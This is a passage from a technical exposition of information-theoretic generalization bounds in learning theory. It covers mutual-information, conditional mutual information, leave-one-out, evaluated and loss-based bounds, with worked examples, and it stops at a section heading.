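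The three ingredients differ in importance. Replacing Q with P_W raises the bound at n = 100 only from 0.02v to 0.02005v. (The paper's formula for this case has n − 1 in place of n and would give a value below the true gap.) In the journal version, Zhou, Tian and Liu (2024) state that also dropping the conditional step does little harm. Their formula does not support this if the exponential average also runs over Zᵢ. Its minimum is then about 0.137v at n = 100, and it shrinks like 1/√n again because b² varies. Fixing Zᵢ therefore serves the same purpose as subtracting the loss of the best model.

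The exact result extends to weighted averages and to outputs with added Gaussian noise, but not automatically to vectors. For two independent coordinates with variances 1 and 9, the bound is 28 per cent too large. Applying the method to each coordinate's share of the loss makes the bound exact. The derivation requires knowing m and v, so it proves that information-theoretic bounds can be tight but does not give a bound that a learner can compute.

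### Subsets and blocks

Between one example and all n lie subsets of k examples. If K is a random subset of size k and Z_K the examples in it, then

|gap| ≤ E_K √(2σ² I(W;Z_K)/k),

where the information is computed separately for each subset. Setting k = n gives the full bound, and k = 1 the per-example bound. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Bassi and colleagues (2020), in *On Random Subset Generalization Error Bounds and the Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, derive the subset and per-example bounds from one framework, and Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, recover the per-example bound within a broader one. By the chain-rule argument, information per example can only grow with k, so k = 1 is the tightest choice when the information is known exactly.

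In practice the information is rarely known, and larger subsets can then be useful. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* (Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues, 2019) measures the information about a small random part of the data after conditioning on the rest. An analyst can use the rest to construct a good reference distribution, which helps with noisy training algorithms. But conditioning can also make the information infinite. This happens when the output is the exact sample mean, because the output and the other n − 1 examples determine the last one.

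Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, divide the training set into n/k fixed blocks S₁, S₂, … and compare the output distribution given each block with a prior Q ("MAC" stands for "mean approximately correct"). For a loss in [0,1] they prove

kl(E[L_S(W)] ‖ E[L(W)]) ≤ (1/n) Σⱼ E[D(P(W|Sⱼ)‖Q)],

where kl(p‖q) is the relative entropy between coin flips with probabilities p and q. In the one-bit example with the best prior, the right-hand side is log 2 and the training risk is 0, so the population risk is at most 1/2, exactly its true value. Since kl(p‖q) is at least 2(p − q)², the gap is at most the square root of half the right-hand side. The paper prints a quarter instead of a half, but that would limit the gap in the one-bit example to 0.416.

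A larger block reduces the cost of a poor prior. The sum over blocks equals

Σⱼ I(W;Sⱼ) + (n/k) · D(P_W‖Q),

so the penalty for a prior that differs from P_W counts once per block. Frey and colleagues illustrate their bounds with the mean of Gaussian draws of variance 1 and a squared loss capped at 1. At n = 100 with Q = P_W, single examples limit the gap to 0.050 and two blocks of 50 to 0.059. If the centre of the prior is off by 0.1, which is one standard deviation of the sample mean, the limits become 0.50 and 0.092. A single block of 100 gives infinity for any prior.

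### What single examples miss

All of these bounds limit the average of L(W) − L_S(W), in which positive and negative differences cancel. Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2022) proved in *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* that per-example information cannot in general limit the average of the squared difference. This is because W can contain information about a combination of examples without containing any about each example alone. For example, if W records whether two fair coin flips agree, it is independent of each flip, but W and one flip together determine the other.

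Their counterexample uses this effect for training sets of size n, where n is any power of two. The examples are random strings of d bits, and a model is a partition of all 2^d strings into groups of n. Given a training set without repeated strings, the algorithm outputs a random partition in which the training set forms one of the groups. The loss on a string is 1 if the strings in its group contain an odd number of ones in total, and 0 otherwise.

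All n training strings belong to the same group, so they all have the same loss, and the training risk is either 0 or 1. For long strings, about half of all groups have an odd total, so the population risk is close to 1/2. The two risks therefore differ by about 1/2 on almost every run, however large n is, and the differences cancel only when averaged over runs. W is still independent of each training example, because the partition does not show which group was used for training, and every string is equally likely to be Zᵢ. With n = 4 and d = 20, the output contains about 40 nats of information about the training set but none about any single example.

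The same construction rules out PAC-Bayesian and single-draw guarantees based on per-example information. Changing the divergence does not help, since every measure of dependence is zero for independent variables. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the algorithm is artificial, and that per-example bounds control the average absolute difference if the training risk never exceeds the population risk. This condition fails for the Gaussian mean, where the training risk is often larger than the population risk.

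Pairs of examples are enough to control the square. Expanding the squared difference produces n terms that involve one example each, which contribute at most 1/n in total for a loss in [0,1], and cross terms that involve two. A cross term would be zero if W were independent of both examples, so the information about the pair limits its size:

E[(L(W) − L_S(W))²] ≤ 1/n + (1/n²) Σ_{i≠j} √(2 I(W;Zᵢ,Zⱼ)).

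This bound is vacuous in the counterexample, as it should be, because the partition and one training string leave only n − 1 possibilities for any other training string.

Larger blocks can give a tighter bound. The proof by Frey and colleagues also bounds the mean squared difference by half the sum of log(2√k)/k and the average divergence (1/n) Σⱼ E[D(P(W|Sⱼ)‖Q)]. At k = 1 this bound never falls below 0.35, but the first term shrinks as the block size k grows. For the capped squared loss with n = 100 and Q = P_W, the bound is 0.15 for pairs and 0.030 for blocks of 50.

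Markov's inequality turns a bound on the mean squared difference between the two risks into a high-probability guarantee, but a weak one. If the mean square is at most 0.030, the risks differ by at most 0.77 with 95 per cent confidence. This bound on the difference grows like 1/√δ as the permitted failure probability δ falls, whereas standard PAC-Bayesian bounds depend on δ only through log(1/δ).

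Frey and colleagues proved that blocks cannot in general close this distance if k/n goes to zero. They constructed an algorithm that usually outputs a model with zero loss but overfits severely on a rare set of training samples. Because these failures are rare, the block bound on the average gap shrinks like 1/√n. A high-probability guarantee must cover the failures once δ is smaller than their probability. If the guarantee depends on δ only through log(1/δ), the factor multiplying that logarithm cannot shrink faster than about 1/log n.

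## Conditioning on a larger pool of examples

I(S;W) is infinite for an algorithm that outputs one of its continuous training examples, even though that output reveals very little of the training set. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid this problem by mixing the training examples with an equal number of unused ones and measuring how much the output reveals about which examples were used. This measure is at most one bit per training example.

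### The supersample

The analysis starts with 2n independent examples in n pairs (Z̃ᵢ⁰, Z̃ᵢ¹), which together form the supersample Z̃. For each pair, a fair coin flip Uᵢ determines which example the algorithm trains on, Z̃ᵢ⁰ if Uᵢ = 0 and Z̃ᵢ¹ if Uᵢ = 1. The other example exists only in the analysis, where it serves as fresh test data. The training set is still n independent draws from the source distribution, so neither the algorithm nor its generalization gap changes.

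The conditional mutual information (CMI) is the information that the output carries about the selection bits U = (U₁, …, Uₙ) once the supersample is known:

CMI = I(W;U|Z̃).

Given the supersample Z̃, only the n fair bits U that select the training set are unknown, so the output W can reveal at most n log 2 nats about them. CMI is H(U|Z̃) − H(U|W,Z̃). The first term equals n log 2 because the bits are independent of the supersample, and the second is never negative. An algorithm that outputs k of its continuous training examples and nothing else has a CMI of k bits.

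CMI also never exceeds I(S;W). The output depends on the pool and the bits only through the training set, so the chain rule gives

I(S;W) = I(W;Z̃) + CMI.

The term I(W;Z̃) measures how much information the output contains about the whole pool, not counting information about which half the algorithm trained on. It is infinite when the output is the sample mean of Gaussian data.

### Deriving the bound

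For a model w, let Δᵢ(w) = ℓ(w, Z̃ᵢ¹) − ℓ(w, Z̃ᵢ⁰). The loss on the unused example of pair i minus the loss on the training example is Δᵢ if Uᵢ = 0 and −Δᵢ if Uᵢ = 1. The gap is therefore

gap = E[(1/n) Σᵢ (−1)^{Uᵢ} Δᵢ(W)].

Now fix the pool and apply the change of measure to W and U, comparing their joint distribution with one in which they are independent. Under independence, each term of the sum is +Δᵢ or −Δᵢ with equal probability. For a loss in [0,1], Δᵢ lies between −1 and 1, so the logarithm of the exponential average of λ/n times the term is log cosh(λΔᵢ/n), which is at most λ²/(2n²). The n terms add up to at most λ²/(2n). Writing I_Z̃ for the information between W and U at a fixed pool, dividing by λ and choosing the best λ limits the average difference for that pool to √(2I_Z̃/n). Averaging over pools gives

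|gap| ≤ E√(2I_Z̃/n) ≤ √(2·CMI/n).

The middle expression is the disintegrated bound, which takes the square root separately for each pool. The last step follows because the square root is concave.

When CMI equals I(S;W), the CMI bound √(2·CMI/n) is twice the mutual information bound √(I(S;W)/(2n)). The factor of two arises because the difference between two losses ranges over [−1,1], while a single loss ranges over [0,1]. The CMI bound is therefore smaller only when CMI is less than a quarter of I(S;W).

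The square-root CMI bound can be vacuous even though it is always finite. It equals 1.18 when CMI is at its maximum of n log 2 nats, and it drops below 1 only when CMI is less than n/2 nats. Lu and colleagues describe CMI bounds as always non-vacuous, which is true of the square-root form only if "non-vacuous" means finite.

A sharper bound holds for a learner that makes no training errors under the 0-1 loss:

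E[L(W)] ≤ CMI/(n log 2).

The proof uses the same change of measure with a different function. Let F be log 2 times the number of errors on the unused examples, or minus infinity if the model makes any training error. For a learner that makes no training errors, the average of F is n log 2 times its expected population risk. When the bits are independent of the model, a pair with exactly one error multiplies e^F by 2 or by 0 with equal probability, which averages to 1. A pair with no errors multiplies it by 1, and a pair with two errors multiplies it by 0. The average of e^F is therefore at most 1 and its logarithm at most 0, so n log 2 · E[L(W)] ≤ CMI. The resulting bound on the risk shrinks as 1/n when CMI stays constant, and it is below 1 until CMI reaches its maximum of n log 2. For learners that do make training errors, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that the expected population risk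 is at most twice the expected training risk plus 3·CMI/n.

Several older notions of stability imply upper bounds on CMI. For instance, Steinke and Zakynthinou show that if replacing one training example changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most δ, then CMI is at most δn, whereas the same condition does not bound I(S;W). An algorithm that publishes one training example at random satisfies the condition with δ = 1/n, so its CMI is at most 1 nat for any n.

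### The one-bit example

With n = 1, the pool contains two coin flips. Half the time they are equal, and the output reveals nothing about which one the algorithm received. Otherwise the output determines the selection bit. CMI is therefore ½ log 2 = 0.347 nats, half of I(S;W), but the bound rises from 0.589 to √(2 × 0.347) = 0.833, compared with a true gap of 0.5.

Part of this increase comes from averaging over the pools before taking the square root. The disintegrated bound takes the square root first. Its value is 0 when the flips are equal and √(2 log 2) = 1.177 when they differ, so the average is again 0.589. The algorithm makes no training errors, so the sharper bound also applies. It gives 0.347/0.693 = 0.5, which equals the true risk.

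An analyst can also condition on just one of the two flips. If U = 0, the output always equals the known flip Z̃⁰, and if U = 1, it does so half the time. The information drops to 0.216 nats, and the square-root bound becomes √(2 × 0.216) = 0.657. This is larger than the mutual information bound of 0.589, even though the information is less than a third as large, so comparing nats across these families is misleading unless the constants are included. Disintegration does not help here, because both values of the known flip give the same information.

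### Conditioning on less

The per-example idea also works with selection bits. In 2020, Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues proved that for a loss in [0,1]

|gap| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √(2 I(W;Uᵢ|Z̃)).

Because the bits are independent, the sum of the n information terms is at most CMI, so this bound is never looser than the original. But it still conditions on all 2n examples, which can be a problem when the algorithm outputs the sample mean. For continuous data, the 2ⁿ possible training sets all have different means. Someone who knows the pool and the exact mean can in principle identify the whole training set, so each information term reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats.

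Zhou and colleagues therefore condition only on the pair that the bit selects from, which replaces I(W;Uᵢ|Z̃) with I(W;Uᵢ|Z̃ᵢ). The bit is independent of the other pairs, so leaving them out cannot increase the information. For the sample mean, the other n − 1 training examples now act as noise. Switching between the two examples in a pair moves the mean by their difference divided by n, which is small compared with the random variation from the other examples.

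*Exactly Tight Information-theoretic Generalization Bounds via Binary Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) goes further and conditions on only one example of the pair, using I(W;Uᵢ|Z̃ᵢ⁰). Some conditioning is necessary because, when the pool is unknown, the training set has the same distribution whatever the bits are. I(W;Uᵢ) is then zero for every algorithm, including those that overfit.

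The table compares these measures on the one-bit example and on the mean of 100 Gaussian draws. For the mean, the bounds apply to any loss in [0,1], such as the squared loss capped at 1.

| Information that the output carries about | One-bit: nats per example | One-bit: bound | Mean of 100 draws: nats per example | Mean of 100 draws: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training set | 0.693 | 0.589 | infinite | infinite |
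| One training example | 0.693 | 0.589 | 0.0050 | 0.050 |
| All selection bits, given the pool | 0.347 | 0.833 | 0.693 | 1.18 |
| One selection bit, given the pool | 0.347 | 0.833 | 0.693 | 1.18 |
| One selection bit, given its pair | 0.347 | 0.833 | 0.0025 | 0.071 |
| One selection bit, given one example of its pair | 0.216 | 0.657 | 0.0013 | 0.050 |

Dong and colleagues call their bound strictly tighter than all others in this family. Their proof compares the information given one example with the information given the pair, so it establishes the ordering within the last few rows but doesn't cover the bound based on single training examples. In square-root form, their bound is looser than that bound in the one-bit example and about equal to it for the sample mean. Their main theorem avoids the square root by comparing the two risks through a Jensen–Shannon divergence, and it gives exactly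 0.5 in the one-bit example.

Conditioning on less also has a drawback, because it can miss the output's dependence on the training set as a whole. In the partition algorithm of Harutyunyan and colleagues, the output is independent of each training example but not of the training set. Given only one pair, the output carries no information about that pair's selection bit, so the pair-conditioned information is zero. Given the whole pool, however, the training examples can be identified as the ones that share a group, and CMI is close to n log 2. CMI can therefore control the size of the difference between the two risks on individual runs as well as its average. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that the mean squared difference is at most (3·CMI + 2)/n.

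Conditioning on a larger pool of examples still does not give strong high-probability guarantees. Consider an algorithm that memorizes its training set with probability p and outputs a fixed model otherwise. Its CMI is about pn bits, so an algorithm that fails badly on one run in a hundred can have a CMI of only 0.01 bits per example. Steinke and Zakynthinou point out that a bound based on CMI cannot guarantee a failure probability below roughly CMI/n.

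### Leaving one example out

A supersample can include just one unused example instead of n. *On Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information For Generalization* (Rammal, Achille and colleagues, 2022) and *Understanding Generalization via Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information* (Haghifam, Moran and colleagues, 2022) concurrently proposed a pool of n + 1 examples, with the algorithm training on all but one. The variable U is then the position of the unused example, uniformly distributed over the n + 1 positions.

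For a fixed pool, let A be the average loss of the output over all n + 1 examples. The loss on the missing example minus the average loss on the other n equals (n + 1)/n times ℓ(W, Z̃_U) − A. If U were independent of W, ℓ(W, Z̃_U) would have mean A for each model, and for a loss in [0,1] it would be sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2. The change of measure then gives

|gap| ≤ ((n + 1)/n) √(I(W;U|Z̃)/2).

This information is easier to compute because, for a known pool, it requires comparing the outputs from n + 1 training sets instead of 2ⁿ. At n = 100, that means 101 training sets instead of about 10³⁰. Rammal and colleagues also connect the information to leave-one-out cross-validation and the stability of the optimization algorithm, and report non-vacuous bounds on large image-classification tasks.

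Lu and colleagues note that the bound takes less computation but is looser. There is no n under the square root, so the bound goes to zero only if the information does. The sample mean of continuous data reveals exactly which example is missing, which makes the information log(n + 1). The bound therefore grows with n, and at n = 100 it is 1.53, compared with 1.18 for ordinary CMI. In the one-bit example, the two pools are the same and so are the bounds.

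### CMI and VC dimension

The lower bound on I(S;W) for threshold learners does not apply to CMI. Steinke and Zakynthinou proved that every class of VC dimension d has an empirical risk minimizer whose CMI is at most d log n + 2 nats, whatever the distribution. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, that is 94 nats, which limits the gap to 0.137. If the learner makes no training errors, its expected risk is at most 0.014.

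The proof counts the outputs that are possible for a given pool of 2n points. The learner puts the models in a fixed order and, when several have the lowest training risk, chooses the earliest. Suppose it outputs h after training on half of the pool. No earlier model can agree with h on the whole pool, because it would have tied with h on the training set and the learner would have chosen it instead. Each possible output therefore gives a different labelling of the pool. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most e²nᵈ labellings of 2n points, and the logarithm of this bound is d log n + 2.

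Without the tie-breaking rule, a threshold learner could encode the entire training set in the later digits of its threshold, because it usually has an interval of equally good thresholds to choose from. It would still make the fewest possible training errors, but its CMI would be close to n log 2.

In the realizable case, where some model in the class makes no errors, the lowest expected risk a learner can guarantee for every distribution is of order d/n. The CMI bound gives d log n/n. The logarithm is easy to remove in some cases, such as the threshold learner that outputs the smallest training point labelled 1. The smallest such point in the pool is in the training set with probability 1/2. If it is not, the next smallest is in the training set with probability at least 1/2, and so on. The entropy of the output given the pool is therefore at most Σⱼ j2⁻ʲ log 2 = 2 log 2, or 1.39 nats,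 for every n. This gives a bound of 2/n on the expected risk, about twice the 1/(n + 1) found earlier for continuous inputs.

*Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) extended this to stable compression schemes, which are learners whose output depends on at most k of the training examples and does not change if any of the others are removed. For example, a support vector machine in d dimensions, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, is a stable compression scheme with k = d + 1. To bound the CMI of such a learner, the proof adds both members of a pair to the other n − 1 training examples. If neither member is among the k that matter for this enlarged set, the output is the same whichever one the algorithm trains on, so it contains no information about that bit. The probability that neither is among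 the k is at least 1 − 2k/n, so each bit contributes at most (2k/n) log 2, and CMI is at most 2k log 2. For a support vector machine in 10 dimensions with 1,000 separable examples, the expected risk is at most 0.022.

### Why proper learners cannot always remove the logarithm

In *Open Problem*, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) asked whether every VC class has a learner whose information complexity is low enough to match the best class-based bounds. They conjectured that a CMI of order d was possible. In *On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes*, Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) showed that proper learners, which must output a model from the class, cannot always achieve this.

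Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose a proper learner had a CMI of at most f(d) and a training risk of at most cd/n for every realizable distribution. Its expected risk would then be at most (3f(d) + 2cd)/n. By Markov's inequality, (3f(d) + 2cd)/(εδ) examples would be enough to bring the risk below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. But Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues had shown that for some classes, every proper learner needs at least a constant times (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples. If δ is fixed and ε is small enough, this lower bound exceeds the sample size above because of the factor log(1/ε). The contradiction arises for every function f that depends only on the VC dimension d.

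The obstacle is a limitation of proper learning, since no proper learner for these classes achieves a risk of order 1/n. Haghifam and colleagues (2021) identified one group of classes that avoid this problem, those with a finite star number. The star number of a class is the size of the largest labelled set that the class can fit exactly and can still fit after any single label is flipped. Thresholds have a star number of 2. If the star number s is finite, some empirical risk minimizer has a CMI of order d log(s/d) once n is at least s.

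The star number also determines how much the full set of error-free models reveals. For example, suppose a class on n points contains the all-zero classifier and, for each point, a classifier that labels only that point 1. Its VC dimension is 1, but its star number is n. If every true label is 0, the error-free models are the all-zero classifier and one classifier for each point absent from the training set. For many pairs in the pool, this set shows which of the two points is missing from the training set, so it reveals a number of bits proportional to n, whereas a learner that always outputs the all-zero classifier would reveal none.

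### Improper learners and the evaluated form

Improper learners may output any classifier, and some achieve a risk of order d/n for every VC class. The natural quantity for them is evaluated CMI, which replaces the model with its losses on the supersample. Information in the late digits of a threshold then counts only if it changes a loss, so every learner that outputs models from a class of VC dimension d has an evaluated CMI of order d log n, even if it has no special rule for ties.

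For a learner without training errors, Haghifam and colleagues prove that evaluated CMI also tracks the risk. If R is the expected population risk, then

(2/3)R ≤ evaluated CMI/n ≤ h(R) + R log 2,

where h(R) is the entropy of a coin with probability R. Evaluated CMI per example therefore goes to zero exactly when the risk does. However, h(R) is about R log(1/R) for small R, so a learner with risk d/n gets an upper limit of order d log n on its evaluated CMI. One such learner is the one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. Over any n + 1 points with labels from the class, it misclassifies at most d when each is left out in turn.

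The leave-one-out pool removes this logarithm. If a deterministic learner makes no training errors, its loss is zero on all n + 1 examples except possibly the one left out. An error reveals which example was left out, and so carries log(n + 1) nats. If the learner gets k of the examples wrong when each is left out in turn, the information is at least k log(n + 1)/(n + 1) and exceeds this by at most k/(n + 1). The leave-one-out error is k/(n + 1), so dividing the information by log(n + 1) gives an upper bound on it.

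For the one-inclusion graph with d = 10 and n = 1,000, this procedure bounds the risk at 0.0114, compared with 0.0100 from direct counting. Haghifam, Moran and colleagues used this connection to recover the optimal order d/n. Hanneke and Wang observe that the leave-one-out form has had few other applications, perhaps because it applies only to learners that fit their sample exactly.

### A majority of five learners

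Hanneke and Wang achieved an evaluated CMI of order d with the ordinary supersample of n pairs. Their learner shuffles the training examples, divides them into five equal parts, trains a base learner on each part and takes a majority vote. The base learner must have an expected risk of order d/m when trained on m examples.

The losses on the pool are a string of 2n zeros and ones, and the information they carry about the selection bits is at most the sum of their separate entropies. A logarithm enters because an error with small probability p has an entropy of about p log(1/p). Suppose a learner makes 10 errors on average on a pool of 2,000 points, with the same error probability of 0.005 on each. The entropies add up to about 63 nats. If the vote were wrong only when at least two of four independent learners were wrong, its error probability on each point would be at most 6 × 0.005² = 0.00015,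 and the entropies would add up to at most about 3 nats.

The general proof groups the points by their error probability. If a base learner makes on the order of d errors on average, at most about 2ʲd points can have an error probability near 2⁻ʲ. With a single learner, the entropy from such a group could be of order jd, and adding up the groups produces the logarithm. Squaring the probabilities reduces each group's contribution to order jd/2ʲ, which sums over all j to a constant times d.

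Hanneke and Wang use five base learners because they want a limit that holds for every realizable pool, including one with deliberately awkward pairs. For such a pool, a base learner has no guarantee on the pairs that its own training part came from, and it might be wrong on all of them. A vote of three fails when two learners are wrong, so on those pairs one more error would be enough, and the probability of a wrong vote would be p instead of p². In a vote of five, at least two of the other four learners must also be wrong. Those four trained on different pairs with independent selection bits, so their errors are independent once the shuffle is fixed.

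The base learner's guarantee assumes independent draws, but the examples in a fixed pool are not random. The algorithm therefore repeats some examples within each part and leaves out others, in the pattern that sampling with replacement would produce. Each part then has the same distribution as n/5 independent draws from the training set. If the limit only has to hold on average over random pools, a majority of three suffices without shuffling or repetition, provided the base learner also has low training risk.

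The result determines the order of growth of evaluated CMI but not its practical size. If R is the base learner's risk guarantee on n/5 examples, the paper bounds evaluated CMI by 1,920·nR bits. Together with the training risk of at most 5R, this bounds the population risk by about 4,000R. A simple count of errors shows that the same vote has a population risk of at most 5R.

The corresponding conjecture for CMI itself remains open. As Haghifam and colleagues proposed it in 2020, every VC class has a learner, possibly improper, with a CMI of at most a constant times d and a training risk of at most a constant times d/n for every realizable distribution. The majority of five does not settle the conjecture, because the proof covers only its errors on the 2n pool points, and its predictions elsewhere may contain more information about the selection bits.

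## Measuring information in predictions and losses

Evaluated CMI can be small when CMI is large because a model affects the generalization gap only through its losses. The derivation of the CMI bound expressed the gap through the difference Δᵢ = ℓᵢ¹ − ℓᵢ⁰ between the output's losses on the two examples of pair i:

gap = (1/n) Σᵢ E[(−1)^{Uᵢ} Δᵢ].

This formula depends on the model only through these differences, so a bound can replace the model with any quantity that determines them. The change of measure works the same way for each replacement. A replacement that keeps less detail can contain less information about the selection bits.

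### From weights to loss differences

Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, replaced the model with its predictions. Their functional CMI (f-CMI) is the information that the predictions on the pool carry about the selection bits. In the per-pair version, for a loss in [0,1],

|gap| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ E√(2 I_Z̃(predictions on pair i; Uᵢ)),

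where I_Z̃ is the information at a fixed pool and the average runs over pools.

This definition does not require the algorithm to have weights. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores its training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored one. Its "model" is the training set, so for continuous data its CMI has the maximum value of n log 2. But if the classes lie far apart, it labels both members of every pair correctly whichever one it stored, so its predictions contain no information about which one that was. Neural networks have a milder form of the same problem, because weights that do not affect the predictions can still store information about the data. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that attackers are better at finding out whether an example was in the training set when they have the weights than when they have only the predictions.

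Losses contain less detail than predictions. Hellström and Durisi (2022), in *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, use the pair (ℓᵢ⁰, ℓᵢ¹), which gives a per-pair version of evaluated CMI. Wang and Mao (2023), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*, keep only the difference Δᵢ. With ten classes, the predictions on a pair have 100 possible values, the pair of 0-1 losses has four, and the difference has three. For a known pool, each quantity is a function of the one before, so the data-processing inequality gives

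I(Δᵢ;Uᵢ|Z̃) ≤ I(ℓᵢ⁰,ℓᵢ¹;Uᵢ|Z̃) ≤ I(predictions on pair i;Uᵢ|Z̃) ≤ I(W;Uᵢ|Z̃).

With only two classes, predictions and 0-1 losses determine each other once the labels are known, and the middle two terms are equal.

Like information about single examples, information per pair bounds only the average gap. In the partition algorithm described earlier, the losses on a single pair reveal almost nothing about its bit, but the losses on the whole pool reveal about half of the bits, because all training losses are equal. Hellström and Durisi therefore bound the mean squared difference between the two risks using the information I in all the losses together. Their bound is 8(I + 2)/n.

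### Dropping the pool

Wang and Mao also removed the conditioning on the pool:

|gap| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √(2 I(Δᵢ;Uᵢ)).

Dropping the pool can only reduce the information, because the bit Uᵢ is independent of the pool. This works for Δᵢ because the loss difference is already computed from the model and the two examples. It would fail for the model itself, since I(W;Uᵢ) is zero for every algorithm.

For the Gaussian mean, this step makes all the difference. With squared loss and a known pool, Δᵢ is a linear function of the sample mean, so it carries as much information as the mean itself, 0.693 nats per pair. Without the pool, the loss on an unused draw Z′ minus the loss on the training draw Zᵢ is

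(Z′ − Zᵢ)(Z′ + Zᵢ − 2W),

a product of two Gaussians that both have variance 2v and whose correlation is 1/n. This slight correlation is the only thing that distinguishes positive from negative differences, and I(Δᵢ;Uᵢ) is about 1/(2n²), or 0.00005 nats at n = 100.

The squared loss is unbounded, so the bound above does not apply directly. Its proof, however, replaces Δᵢ² with its largest possible value, 1. Applying the change of measure to the bit separately for each value of Δᵢ makes it possible to keep the average of Δᵢ² instead:

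|gap| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ √(2 E[Δᵢ²] I(Δᵢ;Uᵢ)).

In the Gaussian example, E[Δᵢ²] is about 4v², and the bound approaches the exact gap, 2v/n. The scale of the losses also matters in some convex problems. *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (Yueksel, 2026) proves that accurate algorithms must have informative loss differences in these problems, so a bound scaled by the range of the loss cannot vanish.

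Neither keeping nor dropping the pool always gives the better bound. In the one-bit example, the loss difference carries 0.347 nats with or without the pool, so dropping it leaves the bound at 0.833. The disintegrated bound is 0.589, but it requires the pool.

### One loss and its rounded version

A single loss ℓᵢ⁰ is enough to compare the two risks. It is a training loss when Uᵢ = 0 and a loss on fresh data when Uᵢ = 1, so I(ℓᵢ⁰;Uᵢ) measures how much information the loss gives about whether the example was in the training set. In the one-bit example, this mutual information is 0.216 nats.

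Exact loss values can reveal membership even when there is no generalization gap. Suppose the training loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the loss on fresh data is 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. Both risks are 1/2, but a single loss value determines the selection bit and so carries 0.693 nats of information about it. Dong and colleagues remove this information by randomly rounding each loss to 0 or 1 in a way that leaves the average loss unchanged. A loss of 1/3, for instance, becomes 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. The rounded loss is then 1 half the time whether or not the example was in the training set, so the information drops to zero.

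Lu and colleagues order the four quantities from largest to smallest as f-CMI, evaluated CMI, loss-difference information and binarized-loss information, and attribute the whole order to data processing. The last step needs one more argument, because a single rounded loss is not a function of the difference. Rounding both losses in a pair with the same random number turns the difference into −1, 0 or 1 without adding information about the bit that records which example was in training. If the two rounded losses are equal, neither gives information about the bit. If they differ, one of them determines the other. The information in one rounded loss is therefore at most the probability that the two differ times the information it carries when they do, and this product equals the information in the rounded difference.

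### Weighting the training risk

The bounds so far limit the plain difference between the two risks, and the square root makes them slow unless something else shrinks with n. A weighted comparison removes the square root. Let p be the expected training risk, q the expected population risk, and B the average of I(ℓᵢ⁰;Uᵢ) over the pairs. For a loss in [0,1], Wang and Mao prove

q ≤ (1 + a)p + B/b

for all positive a and b that satisfy e^{2b} + e^{−2b(1+a)} ≤ 2.

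The proof gives the loss ℓᵢ⁰ a weight of 1 when the example is unused and −(1 + a) when the algorithm trained on it. Twice the average weighted loss is then q − (1 + a)p for that pair. The proof then applies the change of measure to 2b times the weighted loss. If the bit were independent of the loss, and the loss had value x, the average of the exponential would be ½(e^{2bx} + e^{−2b(1+a)x}). This function is convex in x and equals 1 at x = 0. The condition on a and b keeps it at or below 1 at x = 1, so it is at most 1 for all x between 0 and 1. Its logarithm is therefore at most 0 and adds nothing to the bound.

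With zero training risk, a can be arbitrarily large, b can approach ½ log 2, and the bound becomes q ≤ 2B/log 2. This bound has a fast rate if B shrinks like 1/n. For positive training risk, Wang and Mao simplify the condition and obtain q ≤ p + 4B + 4√(pB), which is looser than the bound with the best a and b. For a 0-1 loss with p = 0.05 and q = 0.10, B is 0.0046. The simplified formula gives 0.129, while the best a and b give 0.102.

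Choosing the best a and b for every case is equivalent to a single inequality:

q log(2q/(p + q)) + p log(2p/(p + q)) ≤ 2B.

The same inequality holds if 2B is replaced by the average information in a pair of losses. For the 0-1 loss, this version becomes an equality if all pairs are alike and the model never errs on both members of a pair. Therefore, no inequality of this kind can be tighter for loss pairs when p + q is at most 1.

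Wang and Mao also propose a bound that uses a variance of the training losses in place of the training risk, and they describe it as tighter for fixed constants. However, they derive it from the weighted bound by replacing the training-risk term with something at least as large. Under the proof's conditions on the constants, the variance bound therefore cannot be tighter than the weighted bound with the best a and b, though it can be tighter than the simplified formula.

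### Binary relative entropy

Hellström and Durisi compare the training risk with the average of the two risks, m = (p + q)/2:

kl(p‖m) ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ I(ℓᵢ⁰,ℓᵢ¹;Uᵢ|Z̃),

where kl is again the relative entropy between two coin flips. The average m appears because, if the selection bits were independent of the losses, the "training" example of each pair would be a random member of the pair and its expected loss would be m. There are no constants to choose. For zero training risk, the inequality becomes q ≤ 2 − 2e^{−C}, where C is the right-hand side.

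When the training risk is zero and C is below about 0.27 nats, Hellström and Durisi find that the tightest bound is q ≤ C/log 2, which applies only in this zero-risk case. It is followed, in order, by the binary relative entropy bound, their weighted bound and the square-root bound. For small positive training risks, the binary relative entropy bound is usually the tightest in their comparison, although their weighted bound is tighter in one region. Their weighted bound uses a stricter condition on the constants than Wang and Mao's does. With the best constants and the same pair information, a weighted bound is at least as tight as the binary relative entropy bound whenever p + q is at most 1.

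They also report that the square-root bound is tightest when the training risk and the information are both large. But their comparison assumes that every pair carries the same information, and this cannot happen under that assumption. Since kl(p‖m) is at least 2(p − m)², the binary relative entropy bound then implies the square-root bound. The square-root bound can be tighter when the information varies between pairs, because it averages the square roots of the information, or when it uses a smaller information measure, such as one based on a loss difference without the pool.

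### Binary Jensen–Shannon divergence

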